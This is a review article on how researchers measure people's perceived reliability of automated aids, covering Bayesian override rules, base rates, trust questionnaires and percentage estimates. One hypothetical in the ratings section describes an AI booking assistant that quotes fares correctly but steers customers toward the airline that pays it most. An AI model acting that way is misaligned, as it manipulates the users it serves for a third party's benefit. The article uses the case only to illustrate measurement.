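# Measuring how reliable people think an automated aid is: ratings, percentage estimates and behavior

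## What perceived reliability is and why an override decision needs it

Perceived reliability is a person's belief about how often an automated aid is correct. The aid can be any system, including an AI model, that gives a person a recommendation or an alert about a case and leaves the final answer to that person. Examples are an explosives detector that frames a suspicious area in an X-ray image, a classifier that proposes a label for a photograph, and software that suggests a diagnosis. Psychologists, economists and human factors researchers (who study how people work with technical systems) study this belief because it bears on the decision to follow or override the aid's advice. People reject correct advice when they underrate a good aid and accept mistakes when they overrate a poor one. Researchers can't observe the belief directly, so they ask people about it or infer it from what people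 do, and these methods often give different answers about the same people.

An airport baggage screener searches an X-ray image and decides within seconds whether the bag might contain a prohibited item. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that this decision determines whether the bag goes on to a secondary search. Suppose a screener is 80% confident that a bag contains a prohibited item, but an automated aid that has processed the same image gives an all-clear. One of them is wrong, and the screener has to choose which judgment to follow. A sensible choice depends on how good her own look at the bag was and how good the aid is. If she doesn't know the aid's true record, she can only use what she believes about it.

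### Terms

An aid of this kind gives either an alarm or an all-clear, and a bag either contains a target or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. An alarm is a hit if the bag contains a target and a false alarm if it doesn't. An all-clear is a miss if the bag contains a target and a correct rejection if it doesn't. The aid's reliability is the proportion of all bags it classifies correctly, counting both hits and correct rejections. Its hit rate is the proportion of bags with a target that set off an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the proportion of bags without one that do. The base rate is the proportion of all bags that contain a target.

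Hit rates and false-alarm rates are the probabilities of an alarm for bags with and without a target, but the screener does not know which kind of bag she has when she decides. She can see the aid's output, and predictive value is the probability that a particular output is correct. An aid's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that come from bags with a target, and its negative predictive value is the share of its all-clears that come from harmless bags.

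Trust is broader than any of these. *Trust in automation*, a widely cited review by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that an aid will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed if the aid fails. The review places trust in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior. Perceived reliability is one of the beliefs at the start of this sequence, and accepting or rejecting a recommendation is the behavior at the end. Trust doesn't always lead to use, because an operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

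Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, also distinguish perceived reliability from trust. They treat a person's judgment of the probability that the automation is correct as one especially important component of trust, alongside influences such as personality, workload and the risk attached to the decision. The studies that Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* also show that reported trust is only loosely linked to reliance. Some users reported high trust in an automated system but chose to do the task by hand, while others reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly under heavy workload.

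The terms for behavior are less settled. "Reliance" often means following an aid in any way, as it does in Lee and See, but other researchers use it only for accepting an all-clear and use "compliance" for acting on an alarm. "Dependence" is the more convenient general term for both, and *Transparent systems, opaque results* uses it for the effect of an aid's guidance on the person who receives it. The distinction between compliance and reliance in the narrow sense matters because a person can do a lot of one and little of the other. For example, someone who has seen many false alarms may ignore alarms and still feel safe when the aid is silent.

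Even when researchers agree on what these terms mean, they compute them differently. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) measure compliance as the share of alarm trials on which a screener answers "target present", whether or not the alarm was true. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) measure how much less evidence a person requires before answering "present" after an alarm than when working alone.

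An override is a final answer that differs from the aid's recommendation. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) list the eight combinations of a right or wrong first judgment, a right or wrong aid, and a right or wrong final answer. In two of these, the person keeps a first judgment that the aid contradicts, which they call corrective overriding if the person was right and detrimental overriding if the aid was right. The person cannot tell which of the two she is about to make, so she needs a rule based on probabilities.

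### The simplest override rule

The simplest rule holds under restrictive assumptions. There are two possible answers, and targets are as common as non-targets. Both kinds of error are equally serious. The aid is equally accurate on bags with and without a target, so a single number, r, describes its reliability. The aid's errors are also independent of the person's, meaning that once we know what is in the bag, learning that the person misjudged it does not change the probability that the aid did.

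Let p be the screener's confidence that a target is present after she has examined the image and before she has seen the aid's output. If a target is present, the aid gives a mistaken all-clear with probability 1 − r. If the bag is harmless, it gives a correct all-clear with probability r. There are therefore two ways to arrive at the situation she is in. A target is present and the aid missed it, which has probability p(1 − r), or there is no target and the aid is correct, which has probability (1 − p)r. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the first as a share of the two together:

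P(target present, given the all-clear) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

If all errors are equally bad, the better answer is the more probable one, so she should override when this probability is above one half. That happens when p(1 − r) > (1 − p)r. Multiplying out gives p − pr > r − pr, which simplifies to p > r, so she should override only if her own confidence exceeds the aid's reliability.

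For the screener with a confidence of 0.80, suppose first that the aid's reliability is 0.90. Take 1,000 bags that look to her exactly like this one. About 800 contain a target, and the aid gives a mistaken all-clear on 80 of them. The other 200 are harmless, and the aid gives a correct all-clear on 180. Of the 260 bags the aid clears against her judgment, 80 contain a target, or about 31%, so she should follow the aid and let the bag pass.

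Now suppose she believes the aid's reliability is 0.75. She would then expect it to miss 200 of the 800 targets and clear 150 of the 200 harmless bags, so 200 of the 350 contradicted bags, about 57%, would contain a target. She should override. Only her belief about the aid's reliability has changed from the first calculation. If the true reliability is 0.90, she has reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief, and she will be wrong on about 69% of the bags she overrides. Such underestimates are common, according to earlier experiments summarized in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), because people who expect automation to be flawless tend to give its errors too much weight.

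A mistaken belief about an aid's reliability changes a decision only when the person's confidence falls between the believed and the true reliability. A screener whose confidence is 0.70 follows the aid whether she believes its reliability is 0.75 or 0.90, and one whose confidence is 0.95 overrides it in both cases. A wrong estimate may therefore do little harm in a job where people are nearly always either sure or guessing, but considerable harm in one where they are usually fairly sure.

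Economists and cognitive scientists have reached the same rule in other ways. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) models a worker who labels an image, sees an AI recommendation that differs, and must keep the first answer or switch. Accuracy is highest if the worker switches whenever confidence in the first answer is at or below the AI's probability of being correct. The model compares these two numbers without revising them for the disagreement. This is a shortcut when there are only two possible answers, because exactly one of the conflicting answers is right and their probabilities must sum to 1. Once the conflict is known, 0.80 and 0.90 become 0.31 and 0.69. The shortcut still leads to the same decision, which depends only on which number is larger, and the revision does not change that.

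A reliability of 0.90 is also an average, and an aid may do much better on some cases than on others. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that an AI system's benchmark accuracy gives general guidance but doesn't show how reliable an individual prediction is. Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each output. In Li and Steyvers's model, the person uses Bayes' rule to convert that score into the probability that the prediction is correct, and follows the AI when that probability is at least as high as their own confidence. The person still compares p with r, but r now varies from case to case.

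*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that splits an advised person's accuracy into cases where the person and the aid agree and cases where they disagree, assuming that people keep their answer when the aid agrees with them. If a person is right 80% of the time and an independent aid is right 90% of the time, both are right in 72% of cases, and the advice changes nothing there. Only the person is right in 8% of cases, and only the aid is right in 18%. The person would be right 80% of the time by overriding the aid at every disagreement, 90% by never overriding it, and 98% by always telling good advice from bad. These differences in accuracy come entirely from the cases where the two disagree, which are about a quarter of the total.

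The assumptions are strong, but experimenters can build tasks that come close to them. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, 80 students acted as quality inspectors and sorted faulty products from intact ones by the length of bars on a screen. Half of the products were faulty. A correct decision earned ten points, and either kind of error lost ten. As in the worked example, the better of the two aids had positive and negative predictive values of 0.90 each, and the experimenters adjusted the pictures so that an unaided person would be right about 80% of the time.

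At a real checkpoint, missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag needlessly. These unequal costs move the decision threshold away from one half, by an amount that *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) derives from the value of each outcome. It is also doubtful that the screener's and the aid's errors are independent, since a cluttered bag may cause both to err. Campagner and colleagues assume independence as an idealized baseline. It fits best where neither party has seen the other's answer, and they accept that many deployments depart from it.

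### What "90% accurate" can mean

So far, a single number has been enough to describe the aid because the example assumes that half of the bags contain a target. When targets are rare, describing a 90% accurate aid requires several quite different probabilities.

If 50 of 1,000 bags contain a target (a base rate of 5%), an aid with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% raises an alarm on 45 of the 50 target bags and on 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 45 of its 140 alarms are therefore correct, or about 32%. The other 860 bags get an all-clear, which is correct for 855 of them, or about 99%. Overall, the aid is correct on 900 of the 1,000 bags, or 90%. A screener who heard "90% accurate" and applied that figure to each kind of response would greatly overestimate the reliability of an alarm and underestimate that of an all-clear.

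The aid is less likely to be right when it disagrees with the person. The person who is right 80% of the time and the independent aid that is right 90% of the time disagree on 26% of cases: the 18% where only the aid is right and the 8% where only the person is. The aid is therefore right in about 69% of disagreements. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, but disagreements exclude the cases where both are right, which make up most of the aid's successes. When the two agree, their shared answer is right about 97% of the time.

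The table shows these probabilities for the same aid at both base rates, alongside a person who is right on 80% of target bags and 80% of harmless ones.

| Probability | Half of bags contain a target | One bag in twenty contains a target |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct, over all bags | 90% | 90% |
| Alarm, if a target is present (hit rate) | 90% | 90% |
| All-clear, if the bag is harmless | 90% | 90% |
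| Target present, if there is an alarm | 90% | 32% |
| Bag harmless, if there is an all-clear | 90% | 99% |
| Aid correct, if person and aid disagree | 69% | 69% |
| Aid correct, if the person answers "present" and the aid gives an all-clear | 69% | 98% |
| Aid correct, if the person answers "absent" and the aid gives an alarm | 69% | 11% |

When targets are rare, the 69% figure for all disagreements averages two very different cases: only the aid flags the bag, or only the person does. Most bags are harmless, so whichever one flagged the bag is probably wrong.

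Aids in use show the same spread. Huegli and colleagues report that current explosives detection systems for cabin baggage find 75% to 90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags. For their own experiment with professional screeners, they simulated a system with a hit rate of 75%, a false-alarm rate of 7% and 91% correct decisions overall. Across the 534 test images it gave 48 true alarms and 32 false ones, so 60% of its alarms were correct. Its overall score of 91% was only slightly better than the 88% that a device that never raised an alarm would have achieved, because only 64 of the images contained explosives.

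The experimenters told the screeners the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. To work out the 60% from these, a screener would also have needed to know how many of the bags contained explosives, because, as *Statistical analysis for explosives detection system test and evaluation* notes, the chance that an alarm is genuine (the positive predictive value) depends on how likely an explosive was to begin with. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* raises the question, for future research, of giving operators the positive predictive value itself, because they seem especially sensitive to it where targets are rare.

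### What a measure of the belief has to supply

Researchers measure perceived reliability in three ways. First, they ask people to rate their trust, usually by marking agreement with statements or choosing a point on a scale. Second, they ask for a percentage. Strickland and colleagues analyzed experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an aid and, after each ship, moved a slider from 0 to 100 to answer the question "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" Third, they record how often people follow or override the aid and infer the belief that would explain those choices.

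A result from any of these can serve as r in the override rule only if it is a probability, since the rule compares it with another probability. Trust ratings are hard to use this way. Wiczorek and Meyer discuss a "confidence vs. trust" hypothesis, which says that people follow an alarm system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. This closely resembles the rule p > r. To test the hypothesis, they measured trust and confidence with one question each on five-point scales, with the trust scale running from "not at all" to "very much". A person who marks 4 for trust and 3 for confidence has roughly ranked the two. But a 4 for trust doesn't correspond to a particular probability, such as 0.80 or 0.90, and it need not measure the same quantity as a 4 for confidence. In the screener's case, the answer depended on the difference between 0.75 and 0.90.

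Perceived reliability must also be a probability of the right event. In the derivation, r is the chance that the aid gives the correct output for a bag of a given kind, with or without a target. When the aid is equally accurate on both kinds, r equals its overall reliability, so a question about the next classification can be suitable. Predictive value, the chance that a given output is correct, differs from r when targets are rare. Suppose the screener knows how rare targets are but is still 95% sure that she sees one, and the aid with the 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate gives an all-clear. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a target is present is about 68%, so she should override the aid. If she instead compared her 95% with the 99% of all-clears that are correct, she would let the bag pass. The 99% is high largely because most bags are harmless, which she had already taken into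 account in her own confidence.

The figure also must not already include the person's own skill. Suppose a screener correctly notices that the aid is right 69% of the time when it contradicts her. If she compares that with her confidence of 80%, she will override the aid and be wrong in 69% of those cases. The 69% already depends on her own accuracy, so the comparison counts her accuracy twice. She can still use a belief about disagreements, but she should compare it with 50%.

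Measures of perceived reliability, especially those taken from behavior, can also reflect what people expect to lose by relying on the aid. Almog hired 450 freelance workers to sort blurred images into 16 categories with the help of an AI model, and told them all that the model was 85% accurate. The workers were randomly assigned to two groups. One group knew that the specialist who would evaluate them for further work would see only their final accuracy. These workers changed their answer to the AI's in about 30.5% of cases. The other group knew that the specialist would also see how often they did this. They changed their answer in 26.2% of cases, and their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1% in the first group. The most likely explanation is that the second group expected to be judged worse for relying on the AI.

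In Almog's model, an expected penalty of this kind lowers the confidence a worker needs to keep their own answer. Suppose a worker believes the AI is right 85% of the time and considers being seen to switch as bad as losing five points of accuracy. That worker will keep any answer they are more than 80% confident in. Treating this cut-off as the worker's belief about the AI's accuracy would give an estimate of 80% instead of 85%.

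## Trust questionnaires and single-item ratings

Most researchers measure people's trust in an automated aid with a questionnaire. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use one. A trust questionnaire, or scale, is a list of statements or questions, called items. The person answers each item by choosing a number, and the researcher combines the numbers into a score.

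Researchers have never settled on one questionnaire. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review by Kohn and colleagues, lists thirty kinds of trust measure used with automation. Sixteen are self-reports, nine are behavioral and five are physiological. The most common measure was a custom scale that researchers made for their own experiment, often a single question about how much the person trusted the system. The most common scale with a cited source was the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000.

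### The main instruments

Jian, Bisantz and Drury built their scale by asking people to describe trust and to judge how closely various words were related to trust or distrust, then looking for clusters of similar words. From these clusters they derived twelve statements about "the system". Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust, for example that it is dependable. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

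Researchers score the answers in two ways. Some follow Jian, Bisantz and Drury in treating trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. They reverse the five distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all twelve numbers. Others average the trust and distrust answers separately and report two scores.

The scale is popular despite weaknesses in how it was developed. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires used in research on human-robot interaction, point out that the original paper does not define trust. Its three authors tested single words but published full statements, and they did not report how they turned the words into statements. It is unclear whether they tested the statements.

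Madsen and Gregor, also in 2000, asked a group of experienced computer users to list what they associated with trusting a computer. The researchers checked these ideas against existing theories and arrived at 25 items, answered on a twelve-point scale. The items cover the computer's perceived reliability, technical competence and understandability, as well as the user's faith in it and personal attachment to it. In 2017 Chancey and colleagues adapted the scale to fit Lee and See's account of trust, which distinguishes what the automation does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). They used the reliability items to measure trust in performance, the understandability items for process and the faith items for purpose.

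Körber defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions because one expects it to do something important. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) entry lists the 19 items of the resulting questionnaire. They cover the system's competence, how well the user understands it, familiarity with similar systems, its developers' intentions and trust itself. Three items are about automated systems in general, so they measure the person's outlook more than their view of any particular aid. Researchers can analyze each group of items separately or combine all 19 into one score.

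Long questionnaires interrupt the work, so researchers usually give them at the end of a task. To follow trust from moment to moment, they repeat a single item. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people study 150 pictures and then complete 40 memory trials. In each trial, the person chose which of two pictures they had seen before, read an automated aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether the final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a slider from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", and the researchers converted the slider's position to a number from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect. At the end, they filled in the Jian scale and eight items from an older scale by Muir and Moray.

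### What the items are about

The table groups paraphrased items from three of these scales by content. The grouping is approximate, since a statement such as "I can trust the system" could reflect the content of almost any other row.

| Content | Jian, Bisantz and Drury | Körber | Muir and Moray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and competence | It is reliable; it is dependable | It interprets situations correctly; it may make occasional errors | It performs its function properly; it responds accurately |
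| Predictability | None | It reacts unpredictably; it is hard to tell what it will do next | Its behavior can be predicted from moment to moment |
| Intentions | It is deceptive; it has integrity | The developers care about my well-being | None |
| Familiarity | I am familiar with it | I have used similar systems | None |
| Willingness to depend | I can trust it | I can rely on it | I can count on it to do its job |

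Only two of the twelve Jian items are directly about how well the system performs, and the average gives them no more weight than the others. Suppose two screeners rate the same explosives detector. One gives it 6 for being reliable and 2 for being familiar, the other gives it 4 for both, and they answer the other ten items identically. They get the same trust score, although they disagree about the detector's reliability, which is the one thing the override rule requires.

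Newer scales are just as broad. Akyurt (2026), in *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, collected 263 trust items from 63 recent studies and sorted them into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. The scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) has separate parts for trust in the AI's competence, emotional trust, perceived risk, and benevolence and integrity. Trust on this scale correlated with how often people used generative AI (0.44), their self-esteem (0.28) and their loneliness (−0.31). The lower trust among lonelier people probably reflects more than a lower opinion of the software's accuracy.

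### How well the scales measure trust

Psychologists use factor analysis to check whether the items on a scale belong together. It identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across people. If the Jian scale measures a single attitude, one underlying factor should account for the answers to all twelve items.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 US residents, replacing "system" with "AI" in the wording. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed flawlessly in one video and failed in the other, where the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian or the chatbot made mistakes such as claiming that the sky is brown. A single factor fitted the ratings poorly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06, was 0.157, and its CFI, a measure of fit that should be at least 0.95, was 0.887. Separate factors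 for trust and distrust fitted clearly better, with a CFI of 0.952, but the RMSEA was still too high at 0.103. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two scores.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but were less sure what they meant. All the distrust items are negatively worded, so the second factor might only reflect how people respond to negative statements. Because answers to the twelve items were highly consistent overall, McGrath and colleagues kept the single average. The Scharowski data offer some support for two separate attitudes. Trust and distrust were strongly but not perfectly correlated (−0.70), and positive feelings correlated with trust (0.41) but only weakly with distrust (−0.17). Still, it is hard to separate distrust from a reaction to negative wording with this scale.

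Scores on the Jian and Chancey scales were only weakly related in a study that pooled data from four simple flight-simulator experiments, which suggests that the scales don't measure the same attitude. In the experiments, 129 undergraduates worked with an imperfect alarm system and filled in both scales. The researchers used a multilevel factor analysis, which separates differences between people from changes in the same person across trials. As earlier work had led them to expect, the Jian scale divided into trust and distrust, and the Chancey scale into performance, process and purpose. Trust scores predicted all three parts of the Chancey scale, with small to medium effects, but distrust scores predicted none of them.

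The choice of scale could also change an experiment's conclusion. In one of the four experiments, people doing three tasks at once rated the alarm system higher on the Jian scale than people doing two, but ratings on the Chancey scale were about equal.

The Jian scale also appears to inflate trust. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that it was skewed toward positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. With such a bias, an average above the midpoint may not mean that people lean toward trust. Comparisons between two groups who answered the same items are less affected, because the bias should raise both averages.

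Researchers also often alter the items. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify an established questionnaire, and few check whether the new version still works. Some changes are substantial. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), people rated whether an explanation was reliable and worked without mistakes, whereas the original items are about a system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses ten items adapted from Körber's questionnaire, one of which is about feeling confident in the model's outputs after receiving explanations. A high score on either version could mean that people liked the explanations, whatever they thought of the AI's accuracy.

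### Why a score is not a probability

A point on a trust scale doesn't correspond to a particular probability, and the distances between points are undefined. On a seven-point scale, the step from 5 to 6 may be larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3, but researchers who average the answers assume that all the steps are equal.

People can also interpret the end points of a 0-to-100 slider differently, even though it looks more like a percentage. Two people may both believe that an aid is right 95% of the time and still rate it differently. One may choose the top of the scale, "I trust it completely", because the aid is far better than she is. The other may give it an 80 because he reserves the top for an aid that never errs.

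Items about errors have a similar problem. Someone who agrees that a system might make occasional errors could believe it is right 99% of the time or 80% of the time. The items also don't specify which kind of accuracy to rate. When targets are rare, an aid's all-clears can be right far more often than its alarms, and a screener who knew both figures would have to decide for herself how to rate the statement "the system is reliable".

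Scores also depend on things other than accuracy. McGrath and colleagues asked 270 people to read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Scores on the Jian scale were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the better system. Another 270 people read about systems that differed in integrity, meaning whether they operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. Their scores differed by a similar amount, 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. A low score could therefore mean that a person thinks the aid is often wrong or thinks it doesn't serve the user's goals.

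Keeping only the items that sound most like accuracy doesn't solve this. McGrath and colleagues also produced a short version of the scale with three items: being confident in the AI, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. None of these items mentions integrity, yet scores still fell when people read about an assistant that lacked it. A general dislike of the assistant may have influenced all their answers. They may also have concluded that an unfair assistant would make more mistakes, in which case their belief about its accuracy did change. Researchers can't separate these explanations using a trust score.

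Yang and colleagues found that even slider ratings reflected more than the aid's record. When people started with the right answer and the aid recommended a wrong one, their trust fell by an average of 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer, but by only 3.7 if they kept their own. The aid was wrong in both cases, so people who were only counting its mistakes would have had no reason to lower their trust more in one case than in the other.

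The 40-item questionnaire by Schaefer (2016), as Kohn and colleagues describe it, comes closer to measuring a probability, because people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet various criteria. An answer about how often the robot errs would be a percentage estimate, but an overall score would not, because it would combine that answer with others about different qualities.

### Turning scores into probabilities

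Researchers could try to convert trust scores into probabilities with a calibration study. They would randomly assign people to aids with known reliabilities, give them enough experience to learn how good their aid was, and then have everyone complete the same trust scale. They would fit a curve to the results to link each score to a reliability, and would then need to test the curve on new people.

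Yang and colleagues' experiment has most of what this requires, although they did not design it for that. The table gives the average scores, out of 100, at the end of the experiment.

| Aid's reliability | Slider | Jian, Bisantz and Drury | Muir and Moray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

Each scale would need its own curve. People who had used the 80% reliable aid gave it an average of about 74 on the slider, which could be read as a slightly low estimate of its accuracy. Their average on the Jian scale was 54. Read as a percentage, that would mean they thought the aid was barely better than guessing at choosing between two pictures. The scores also rose unevenly. Between 70% and 80% reliability, the slider average rose by 17 points and the Jian average by less than 4. Between 80% and 90%, the slider average rose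 by 8 and the Jian average by 11. With only 75 people in three groups, some of this unevenness may be due to chance.

A curve fitted to these averages would be of little use for interpreting one person's rating. Slider ratings had a standard deviation of 25.7 points in the 70% group and 15.0 in the 90% group, so a rating of 74 is within one standard deviation of the average in all three groups. The screener who is 80% confident that a bag contains a target should make opposite decisions with an aid whose reliability is 0.70 and one whose reliability is 0.90.

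A deeper problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the study would link scores to the aids' actual reliability, while the researchers want to know how reliable people thought the aids were. If everyone who used the 90% reliable aid believed it was right only 80% of the time, the curve would still match their scores with 90%. When a later user gave the same score, the researchers would conclude that this person believed the aid was 90% reliable, and they would miss the underestimate. To prevent this, they would have to know what participants in the calibration study believed. They could tell participants the exact reliability, but they would still have to check that participants accepted it. They could also ask each participant for a percentage, but that is the kind of number they were trying to derive from the trust score.

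A curve from one task may also be wrong for another. In one of the flight-simulator experiments, the alarm system was 70% reliable throughout, but people trusted it less when the tracking task they did at the same time was harder. Using a curve from the easier condition to convert scores from the harder one would therefore give too low a reliability.

Trust ratings also depend on people's own ability. In the memory experiment, a correct recommendation raised trust by an average of 1.9 points when it led someone to correct a wrong answer, but by only 1.2 points when the person was already right. An equally accurate aid would therefore probably get higher ratings on a task people find difficult than on one they find easy. The stakes may matter too. Scharowski and colleagues' participants rated the risk at 39 out of 100 in the flawless car video and 8 in the flawless chatbot video. If perceived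 risk affects how much trust people report, a curve from chatbots won't work for cars.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still useful for the many questions about trust that don't require a probability. A designer may want to know whether users trust a new version of an aid more than the old one, or whether their trust recovers after a failure. Ratings are enough for this if they rise and fall with trust and people answer the same items under similar conditions.

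Trust ratings usually rise when an aid gets better. The average on all three of Yang and colleagues' measures increased with each step in reliability. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, whether the AI worked or failed accounted for about 45% of the variation in trust scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pooled correlations from 16 studies and found an average correlation of 0.41 between trust and characteristics of the automation, compared with 0.16 for characteristics of the person. These results don't show that people's trust is justified. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) notes that a high or low score alone can't establish good judgment, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, cite evidence that trust measurements are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI when they should.

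Ratings are also quick. In-person participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment took about 13 seconds per trial, including both choices, a confidence rating and the trust slider. Researchers can therefore track how trust changes after individual errors, which a long questionnaire at the end wouldn't show. The three-item version of the Jian scale is a compromise between a single rating and the full scale. In McGrath and colleagues' tests, each with about 180 people, both versions detected differences in performance and integrity and predicted people's intentions to use the assistant about equally well. These tests used written descriptions, so they don't show how the short scale performs when people work with a real aid.

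Trust questionnaires ask about more than accuracy, which makes their scores hard to convert into a probability but can also be an advantage. For example, a flight-booking assistant could quote every fare correctly and still steer customers toward the airline that pays it the most. A customer who knew this might rate its accuracy at 100% but have good reason not to follow its recommendation. Her answers to items about deception and integrity would reveal this concern, while a question about how often the assistant is correct would not.

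## How percentage estimates follow an aid's real accuracy

A researcher who only wants to know how often a person thinks an aid is correct can ask for a percentage. Unlike a trust rating, a percentage has the same unit as the aid's record, so the researcher can compare the two directly. Estimates are sensitive if they rise when the aid is better and fall when it is worse, and calibrated if they match the true figures. Estimates can be sensitive without being calibrated. For example, someone who answers 60% for an aid that is right 70% of the time, and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time, has noticed the whole difference between them but is ten points too low on each. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both sensitivity and calibration in users of a decision support system.

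### Underestimation in early studies

In 2001, Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang published *Automated diagnostic aids*, an early study of how people judge imperfect aids. Later researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, cite it mainly as one of the studies in which people thought an imperfect aid was less reliable than it was. Zhang and colleagues also cite it as evidence that people may make better diagnoses with such an aid than without it, so underestimating the aid can lead people to neglect help that would have improved their work.

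What people hear about an aid beforehand also affects their estimates. In an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers that Zhang and colleagues describe, people managed a simulated warehouse with the help of an aid that was right 75% of the time. The experimenters told some people that the aid was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%. Those who heard 60% or 75% underestimated the aid, and those who heard 90% came closer to the truth. If all three groups gave the aid's errors too much weight, the inflated description would have offset that mistake in the 90% group, so their closer estimates don't show that they judged its performance better.

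People also revised their estimates when an aid got better or worse in a simulated X-ray task by Pop and colleagues. The aid's reliability began at 60%, 80% or 100% and was later 80% for everyone. People who expected a lot from automation reacted more strongly to the changes. But Merritt and colleagues found no evidence that people who adjusted their perceived reliability and trust to changes in an aid performed better or caught more of its failures. This may be because a wrong estimate often leads to the same decision about whether to override the aid.

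In most of these early studies, participants gave an estimate after a block of many cases. The results show people's estimates at the end of the block, but not how each success or error changed them.

### Asking after every case

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) asked participants for an estimate after every case in two experiments. A companion paper from the same year used the same method in a third experiment. In total, 260 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia took part for course credit.

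The students used a set of rules to classify vessels on a map of the sea into six types, such as cargo ship. For each vessel, the student chose a type, reported their confidence, saw the aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. The next screen showed the correct answer along with the student's and the aid's. There, the student used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The slider returned to 50 before each new estimate so that students would not just leave their previous answer in place.

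The experimenters changed the aid's reliability during the session without telling the students. The table shows what each group experienced.

| Experiment | Group | Aid's reliability, in order |
|---|---|---|
| One shift (120 vessels) | High | 90% for 40 vessels, then 75% for 80 |
| | Low | 60% for 40 vessels, then 75% for 80 |
| Alternating (160 vessels) | Start-high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 vessels each |
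| | Start-low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 vessels each |
| | Constant | 75% throughout |
| Temporary drop (160 vessels) | Small drop | 90% for 40 vessels, 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| | Medium drop | 90% for 40 vessels, 50% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| | Large drop | 90% for 40 vessels, 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

Only the students in the temporary-drop experiment received a reliability figure in advance. The experimenters told them the aid had been 90% reliable in the past, which was also its reliability at the start of the session.

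On average, the estimates moved toward the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully reached it. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students who had experienced a period of low reliability still gave lower estimates after the aid was working well again. Estimates also depended heavily on whether the aid had just been right or wrong, which psychologists call a recency effect.

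Because estimates lag behind changes in the aid's reliability, people don't always underestimate it. The same student could overrate the aid soon after it got worse and underrate it soon after it recovered.

Some of the lag is unavoidable, because a few cases contain little information about a change. An aid that drops from 90% to 85% reliability makes an average of three errors in 20 cases instead of two, but an aid that stays at 90% makes at least three errors in about a third of all runs of 20. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyzes an experiment on changes this small, in which 60 people worked with aids that silently lost 0%, 5% or 10% of their reliability. It tracks when people first reported a change, over windows of 20 to 100 trials. The students in the vessel experiments lagged even though most of the shifts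 they faced were much larger.

The recency effect is harder to defend as a response to these particular aids. The experimenters fixed the number of correct answers in every block of eight or ten vessels, so an error slightly raised the chance that the next answer would be right. In a block with nine correct answers out of ten, for example, the aid could not make a second mistake. Students who lowered their estimates after an error were therefore moving them in the wrong direction for the rest of that block. But they had no way of knowing this, and outside the laboratory errors often come in clusters, because a sensor may be failing or someone may be attacking the system. A person who gives recent errors extra weight then notices the problem sooner.

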